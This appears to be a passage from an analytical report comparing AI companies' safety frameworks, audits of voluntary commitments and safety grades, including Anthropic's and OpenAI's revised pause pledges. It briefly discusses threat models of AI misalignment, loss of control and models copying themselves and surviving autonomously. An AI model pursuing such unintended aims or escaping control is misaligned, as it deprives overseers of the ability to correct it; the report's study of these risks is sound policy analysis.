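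None of the four layers includes a penalty, names an auditor or requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. None sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so that threshold still has to come from the signatories' own frameworks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord's biggest gap is that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes that person independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

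Desai describes the gap accurately, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits, and stricter standards for auditors would presumably bring it business. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. These would help, but they would not change who chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat had licensed its auditors for years, and they still misreported pollution at the plants that hired them.

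### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company is supposed to decide in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It first identifies the risks it will watch for. METR found that the most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each risk, the company describes a threat model, which is a plausible path from the model's abilities to large-scale harm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out xAI for publishing five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

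Companies' frameworks cover quite different risks. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, focuses on risks such as malware and illegal discrimination. It leaves out models that act or copy themselves autonomously, saying that research on the likelihood of such harm is still immature.

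The company then sets capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk applies if a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its "Critical" threshold applies if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the laboratory work without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. Meta's critical threshold, its most serious, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Because OpenAI's baseline is fixed while Meta's rises as other tools improve, a model that helps a novice build a weapon could exceed OpenAI's High threshold but not Meta's critical one if the novice could get the same help elsewhere.

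Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They might use extra training or software tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. If they make less effort than an attacker would, they learn little about the danger from a low score. Tests also need repeating, because new tools can make an existing model more capable. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

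If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to apply matching safeguards. Some protect the model weights from theft. Others, such as filters, monitoring and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, limit what users can do with the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them during development too. Without that earlier requirement, a company could use a very dangerous model internally for months before it had to apply any safeguards.

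At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made this decision. Their reports went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

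Finally, the company reviews the framework itself as it learns more. All twelve frameworks provide for this, but METR found that other elements are less common.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
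| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 |

METR checked whether an element was present, so a firm promise and a tentative one can count equally. For example, eight companies state conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to stop when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

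### One decision, on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows how a company applies its thresholds. Its policy distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making new ones. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that it treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Treating a model as having a capability is cautious because the company can apply safeguards without first proving that the model would help someone build a weapon.

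CB-2 is harder to judge. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on a related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked whether the model could let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. Anthropic ran automated tests and tests with human participants, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR noted that the assessment depended heavily on the tests with people. Such tests are difficult for an outsider to repeat. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, in which a model designs RNA sequences, dated from May 2026.

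In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic placed the models below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could make well-resourced threat actors significantly more capable.

Whether such a model crosses the threshold depends on the wording. In version 2.2 of the policy, the top threshold for these weapons was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems to differ little from that, but Anthropic had since rewritten its thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, CB-2 used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under version 3.3, a model must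 be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification, which may be accurate if the company had always understood the threshold that way. But a model can help a capable team a great deal without replacing its best scientists, and the new wording makes it easier for such a model to be classified as below CB-2. An outsider told only that Mythos 5 was "below CB-2" would not know most of this.

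Thresholds also matter less in Anthropic's policy than they did. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models together. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of the concrete tests, so those tests could no longer show how dangerous it was, and the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low rested partly on judgement. An overall assessment may well describe the risk better than a threshold that tests can't locate, but it is harder for an outsider to say that a company got it wrong.

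### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of companies' written commitments. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions: risk identification (how a company finds dangers), risk analysis and evaluation (how much risk it accepts and how it turns that into measurable thresholds), risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring), and risk governance (who decides and who checks).

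Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, for 780 scores in all. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the matter, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. The criteria carry different weights, but the four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's overall score of 34% is the average of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

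| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
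| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, while frontier AI companies began writing frameworks in 2023. It is more telling that the median score is 18% when a company could reach 54%, at least on paper, by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve companies has already written for each criterion.

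That figure probably makes the industry look slightly better than it is, because taking the highest of twelve scores that depend on judgement tends to select those the researchers set too generously. Some of the best provisions may also be easy to write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They point out that a company with less capable models may face less pressure to act on an ambitious promise.

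The gap between the median and the best practice is 55 percentage points for governance, 33 for treatment, 31 for identification and 22 for analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, such as the risk officers, internal auditors and board committees that banks and airlines have long had. In risk analysis, good methods may not exist yet.

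No company fully states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A full statement would give both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than 500 million dollars in damage. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's figures for misuse are more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards are strong enough by its own standard.

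Nine of the twelve companies also scored 0% for processes to find dangers outside their chosen risk categories, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's earlier framework had provided for a dedicated workstream to look for such dangers. A company that tests only for weapons, hacking and automated research could miss a new kind of danger until the model is in use, and most of the frameworks say little about looking for new risks after release.

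The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Most companies that address this risk describe research they intend to do. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" for safety without explaining how it would produce one, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for its highest threshold. OpenAI had the top score, 30%, and listed properties that a safe model should have, but it gave no measurable test for them. The low scores may reflect the state of the science more than a lack of effort. If so, a company could follow its framework and still have no adequate safeguards when a model became hard to control.

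Independent checking was also weak. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised an external review roughly once a year of whether staff had followed procedure, but not of whether the safeguards worked. All twelve companies scored 0% for letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

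The White House Accord would fill some of these gaps. Among its six signatories, only OpenAI scored above 25% for a board committee that oversees AI risk, and none scored above 25% for internal audit. If all six keep to the December timetable, each will have an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee by early 2027, which would be a large change in governance. But the auditors would still work with vague thresholds, and the companies have not promised to publish the auditors' findings.

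Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They scored documents, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that writes well. They also didn't judge the quality of the promised processes, so a company could score highly for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. People could reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, though the researchers published their reasoning for every score.

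The study's ranking also calls for caution because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and because the study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Rankings also depend on what a researcher counts. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers conduct and research as well as frameworks, but SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit about threat models and monitoring.

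### Whether vagueness is a fault

Companies can reply that firm promises would be premature. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict harm or which safeguards will hold up against determined attackers, so a numerical threshold chosen today may measure the wrong thing. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding is still developing. Some critics also argue that rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. For example, a company that must stop at a threshold might look for reasons to conclude that its model is still below it.

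A threshold can be precise without being useful. OpenAI's framework contains one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself. A model crosses it if it helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this continues for several months. An outsider with the right data could check that, but nobody could be sure until the acceleration had been under way for months.

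Stelling and colleagues accept part of this reply. They distinguish between a framework that helps a company learn and one that lets outsiders hold it to account. Discretion is reasonable in a framework meant for learning, and they find that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. They do not say which purpose a framework should serve. Without binding law, it seems fairly clear that it should serve accountability, because pressure from customers, journalists and investors has to replace a regulator's, and they have little basis for applying it if they can't check the framework.

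Immature science also explains some gaps much better than others. It reasonably explains why companies have no measurable safeguards against loss of control, but not why a company can't say who makes the final decision, protect employees who report a breach, or promise not to edit an evaluator's findings. Other industries settled these matters long ago, and the typical framework falls furthest short of the best on governance. Detailed promises also create legal exposure, which gives companies another reason to be vague. California, for example, can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

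Clauses that depend on what competitors do are harder to judge. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had developed equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, the company would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

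The argument has some force, because a careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others behave. Similarly, in the repeated game between two companies, each stays careful only while it expects the other to. But if several companies apply the same reasoning, each can describe the risk it adds as small while the total keeps growing. One reckless developer could then lead all the others to loosen their safeguards without any of them breaking a promise.

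### What experts rate as effective

Expert surveys offer another standard for judging the frameworks' contents. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations about 50 practices that developers of highly capable AI might adopt. On average, respondents agreed with all 50, and 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of models, restrict how people use them, and red-team them.

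Near-unanimous agreement does not help much in choosing between practices. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) helps more, because it reports a survey in which 76 experts judged 27 measures. The respondents included specialists in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons and discrimination as well as AI safety. They rated three measures highest across the kinds of risk: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before deployment, and assessing risks before deployment.

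The frameworks match this list best on risk assessment. Nine of the twelve frameworks METR counted specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models. The frameworks are much weaker on outside audits before deployment. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored highest for letting outsiders replicate evaluations, at 50%, but left their involvement to its own discretion. The Accord's auditor will examine whether a company's controls work, but this need not include testing each new model before release.

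Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for saying what they would share with governments and other companies, while seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. The Accord commits its signatories to meet and develop standards, but none of its four layers requires them to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

Schuett and co-authors finished their survey before any company had published a framework, and both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. Both measured opinion, since nobody had data on how much harm these measures prevent. The surveys and SaferAI's scores are also not fully independent, because Stelling and colleagues say that many of their scoring criteria include practices that Schuett's respondents supported. A framework that scored 100% would therefore contain much of what experts recommend, but no trial like the one in Gujarat has measured how much safer its models would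 be.

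## Audits of whether companies did what they promised

A detailed framework does not guarantee that a company will follow it, and a company may do more than a vague pledge requires. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) compares the public record of all 16 signatories with the eight White House commitments of 2023. Eight companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

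### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores across the 16 companies. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the commitments called for, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

The commitment to protect model weights, for example, has three parts: a suitably secure environment for the weights, a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and access only for staff whose jobs require it. Each part became one indicator. To score a point, a company had to describe measures that applied specifically to its models, so general good practice in cloud security did not count.

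OpenAI scored two out of three, or 67%. It described secure research environments and a system controlling access to the model weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. Anthropic also scored 67%. It described an insider-risk programme and security controls for the weights, but did not specifically say that it limited staff access to them. Inflection scored zero because the access restrictions it described covered data and code, not weights. Meta also scored zero. It had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of having done so.

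The average for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Both figures include a zero for Palantir. The detailed tables instead give it full marks by default because it isn't known to develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
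| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Across all 30 indicators, the average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. None had a lasting programme to help citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government.

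The overall average is a poor measure of progress on systemic risk because it includes matters such as watermarks and training for workers. Red-teaming, information sharing, weight security and vulnerability reporting bear more directly on severe harm. The average company scored about 36% on the 12 indicators for those four commitments. But several signatories build no frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged about 68% on the same indicators, while the other ten companies averaged about 17%.

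### What a zero or a one can mean

A company may score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

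Companies have much less excuse for publishing nothing about how they handle vulnerability reports from outsiders, because a company that pays outsiders to find flaws has to tell them about the offer. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and in most of those cases the most likely explanation is that the company had no such offer for its AI systems.

For the same commitment, the scoring was stricter than the promise. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored the two alternatives as separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each satisfied one, received 50%, although on a plain reading one was enough. Giving those five companies full marks would raise the average from 34% to 50%.

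A score of one can also be misleading. Half of the signatories received full marks for watermarking because their main models produced no sound or images, so they had nothing to mark. Without those four points, Inflection's overall score would fall from 37% to 27%. Companies also received credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

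Even a deserved point doesn't show that the pledge changed what the company did. A company that sells AI to banks would probably have secured its models and published their capabilities even if the White House hadn't asked. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed, and the audit includes neither.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, and those of September 2023 averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and everyone else 41%. These are nearly the same comparison, because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, which was below the September average. Signing early or joining the Forum may not have made companies behave better. The early group consisted mostly of large frontier developers with big safety teams, and Wang and colleagues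 suspect that these companies' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

Forum members also received two of the 30 points because the Forum gives them a way to share non-public information. This makes the comparison a little circular, but it accounts for less than 7 percentage points of the gap of about 34.

Finally, the scores depend on judgement. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, before the whole team settled the rest. Two people choosing "yes" or "no" by coin flip would agree on about 50%. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. A promise to "advance privacy", for example, seems hard to score without inventing a standard for it.

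### Three changes to the next pledge

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, stating a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also want commitments to fit a company's role in the supply chain, since a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. Their example is a set of 2024 White House commitments on sexual imagery made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because the two companies run different platforms.

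They also recommend public verification. Six months after signing, companies could publish a report that lists what they did for each commitment and, ideally, what they changed because of it. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Auditors can check the claims on such a page, although the page itself does not prove them. Without one, companies tend to judge their own compliance generously. Meta, for instance, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

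The White House Accord of 2026 follows this advice only in part. Its deadlines make it more precise, but it sets the same commitments for Nvidia, best known for its chips, as for Anthropic, and it does not provide for public verification.

### Safety grades in July 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

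| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

Four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. Some of these changes are probably small. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed its old grade by 0.02, and Meta passed the boundary for a D+ by the same margin. xAI and DeepSeek fell further. A D starts at 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. The institute also added two indicators, on military use and the handling of major safety incidents, which makes the two editions slightly less comparable.

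According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting alternative. The grades alone are weak evidence of this, since those of the top three companies barely changed. Stronger evidence is the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger levels.

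The seven experts graded companies against absolute standards of good practice, not by the share of promises they kept, so a company could keep every promise it made and still fail because it had promised too little. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed, whereas Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores with reasons.

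The institute's own views also affect the result a little. On two of the ten information-sharing indicators, companies score higher for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. A company might decline to endorse that statement for reasons unrelated to its safety practices.

### Transparency scores since 2023

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish a narrower measure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models, including the training data, the computing power used and what happens after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports average scores of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM scored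 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle.

The fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the new edition added indicators and made several others stricter. It also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. These newcomers don't account for the whole decline, because even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had scored zero, the nine returning companies would have averaged only about 55. It is unclear how much of the remaining decline comes from companies disclosing less and how much from stricter questions.

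A high score would show that a company has disclosed a lot about its model, not that the model is safe. For systemic risk, failure to report results on standard tests of responsible AI matters more than the average score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of frontier models rarely report these results, so outsiders have trouble comparing the models' safety.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

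One of the Seoul promises, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easy to check. SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they did not sign in Seoul, so they broke no promise. These counts show who had published by a later date, but not which of the ten were on time.

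### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Promises to report on individual models are harder to judge. For example, on 25 March 2025 Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Critics said Google had promised governments such reports and had now released its most capable model without one.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental. She said the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. In mid-April, Google published a short card that some experts found too sparse to be of much use. It added more detail later that month.

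In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, some of them conducted by outside testers.

The two sides mostly agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether an experimental model that anyone can use has been released. The Seoul text also sets no deadline for companies to publish a model's test results. Google's reading is possible, but it defeats much of the purpose of a report, because people could misuse the model during the weeks before outsiders could read about its risks. A yes-or-no audit would also have missed the delay, since Google would have scored 0 for public reporting if audited on 1 April and 1 if audited on 1 May.

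### Where the audits agree and where they differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top three places in both the audit of the 2023 commitments and the *AI Safety Index*, although the two used evidence from different dates and had different scorers. This agreement makes it reasonably likely that these companies do more, or at least document more, than their rivals. xAI does badly on safety grades and transparency, and its framework received only 16% from SaferAI.

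IBM's results show how much a company's score depends on the audit's questions. IBM came first by a wide margin for transparency in 2025. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues gave it zero for red-teaming, for weight security and for letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, and it is missing from the list of companies with safety frameworks. IBM may have improved during 2025, but the results are compatible even if it didn't, because a company can describe its training data thoroughly and say almost nothing about whether its models could help someone build a weapon. The company ranked first for transparency is therefore probably not the one best prepared for systemic risk.

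The audits are also not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the audit of the White House commitments and the transparency index, and the audit's method came from an earlier edition of the index. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, though Wan and colleagues state that they had finalized all the scores by then and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

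Like SaferAI's scores, all three projects rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues could establish that OpenAI says it controls access to its model weights. Someone would have to test those controls from inside the company to learn whether they would stop a determined thief.

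## Cases in which commitments were kept, changed or dropped

An audit records what a company had published by a certain date, so it can't show what the company will do once keeping a commitment means losing money or a lead over its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their commitments as competition grew. In 2026, OpenAI also interrupted its own training and held back a model for safety reasons.

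### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Version 2.2 made an exception if a rival was already as dangerous and less careful, but otherwise the duty to pause did not depend on what other companies did.

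Anthropic had loosened some details of its commitments before 2026. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to further tests, rather than automatically trigger stronger safeguards. But it kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

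Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development or deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
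- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless. A pause would probably hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and the repeated game between two companies predicts that they will stop being careful under the same conditions. The bar for a "highly capable" model is also high. Anthropic's working test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but not speed up AI progress that much would trigger neither promise, though Anthropic could still choose to hold it back.

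Anthropic also openly promises less than it thinks the danger calls for. If a model could help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer protect it well enough that even attackers with ample money and staff would be unlikely to steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and extend them to more uses.

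Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem: the overall risk depends on what several developers do, so no single developer controls it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

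Whether one company's pause lowers the total risk depends on how it affects the company's rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies each run an independent 1% risk per year of catastrophically losing control of a model. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 3%. If one company pauses and the risk at the other two stays the same, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the other two had relied on its safety research and example, and losing these raises the risk at each to 1.5%, the chance remains about 3%.

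So the argument works for accidents only if a pause would raise rivals' risk by a fairly large amount, because every active developer adds its own danger. It works more easily for misuse, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one model, and withdrawing one of three similar models may hardly hinder them. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of how much rivals' risk would rise if the company paused. A pause might also lower their risk by giving governments a reason to act or making it embarrassing for rivals to continue. A company in a race has an obvious interest in believing that its participation makes the race safer, though the belief may be correct.

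Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to explain itself more. Every three to six months, it must produce a Risk Report that gives its reasons for thinking the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. Anthropic also publishes goals for improving its safeguards, but it calls these goals "not hard commitments".

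Outsiders can easily verify that the policy's text changed, and its change log gives reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that without such logs outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat. Even with a log, people disagree about whether this change was legitimate. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

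Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so it probably broke no rule by revising it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no chance to object before then. People had valued the pledge to pause because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, but Anthropic cited that pressure when it withdrew the pledge, which had never forced a long pause.

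Anthropic put version 3.1 of the policy into effect on 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 3.4 still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, added a clause about competitors' behaviour ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

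OpenAI's reason resembles Anthropic's. It argues that a careless release by another company could raise the danger to everyone, and that OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards in response, and also listed them in its announcement. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has made such a release, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

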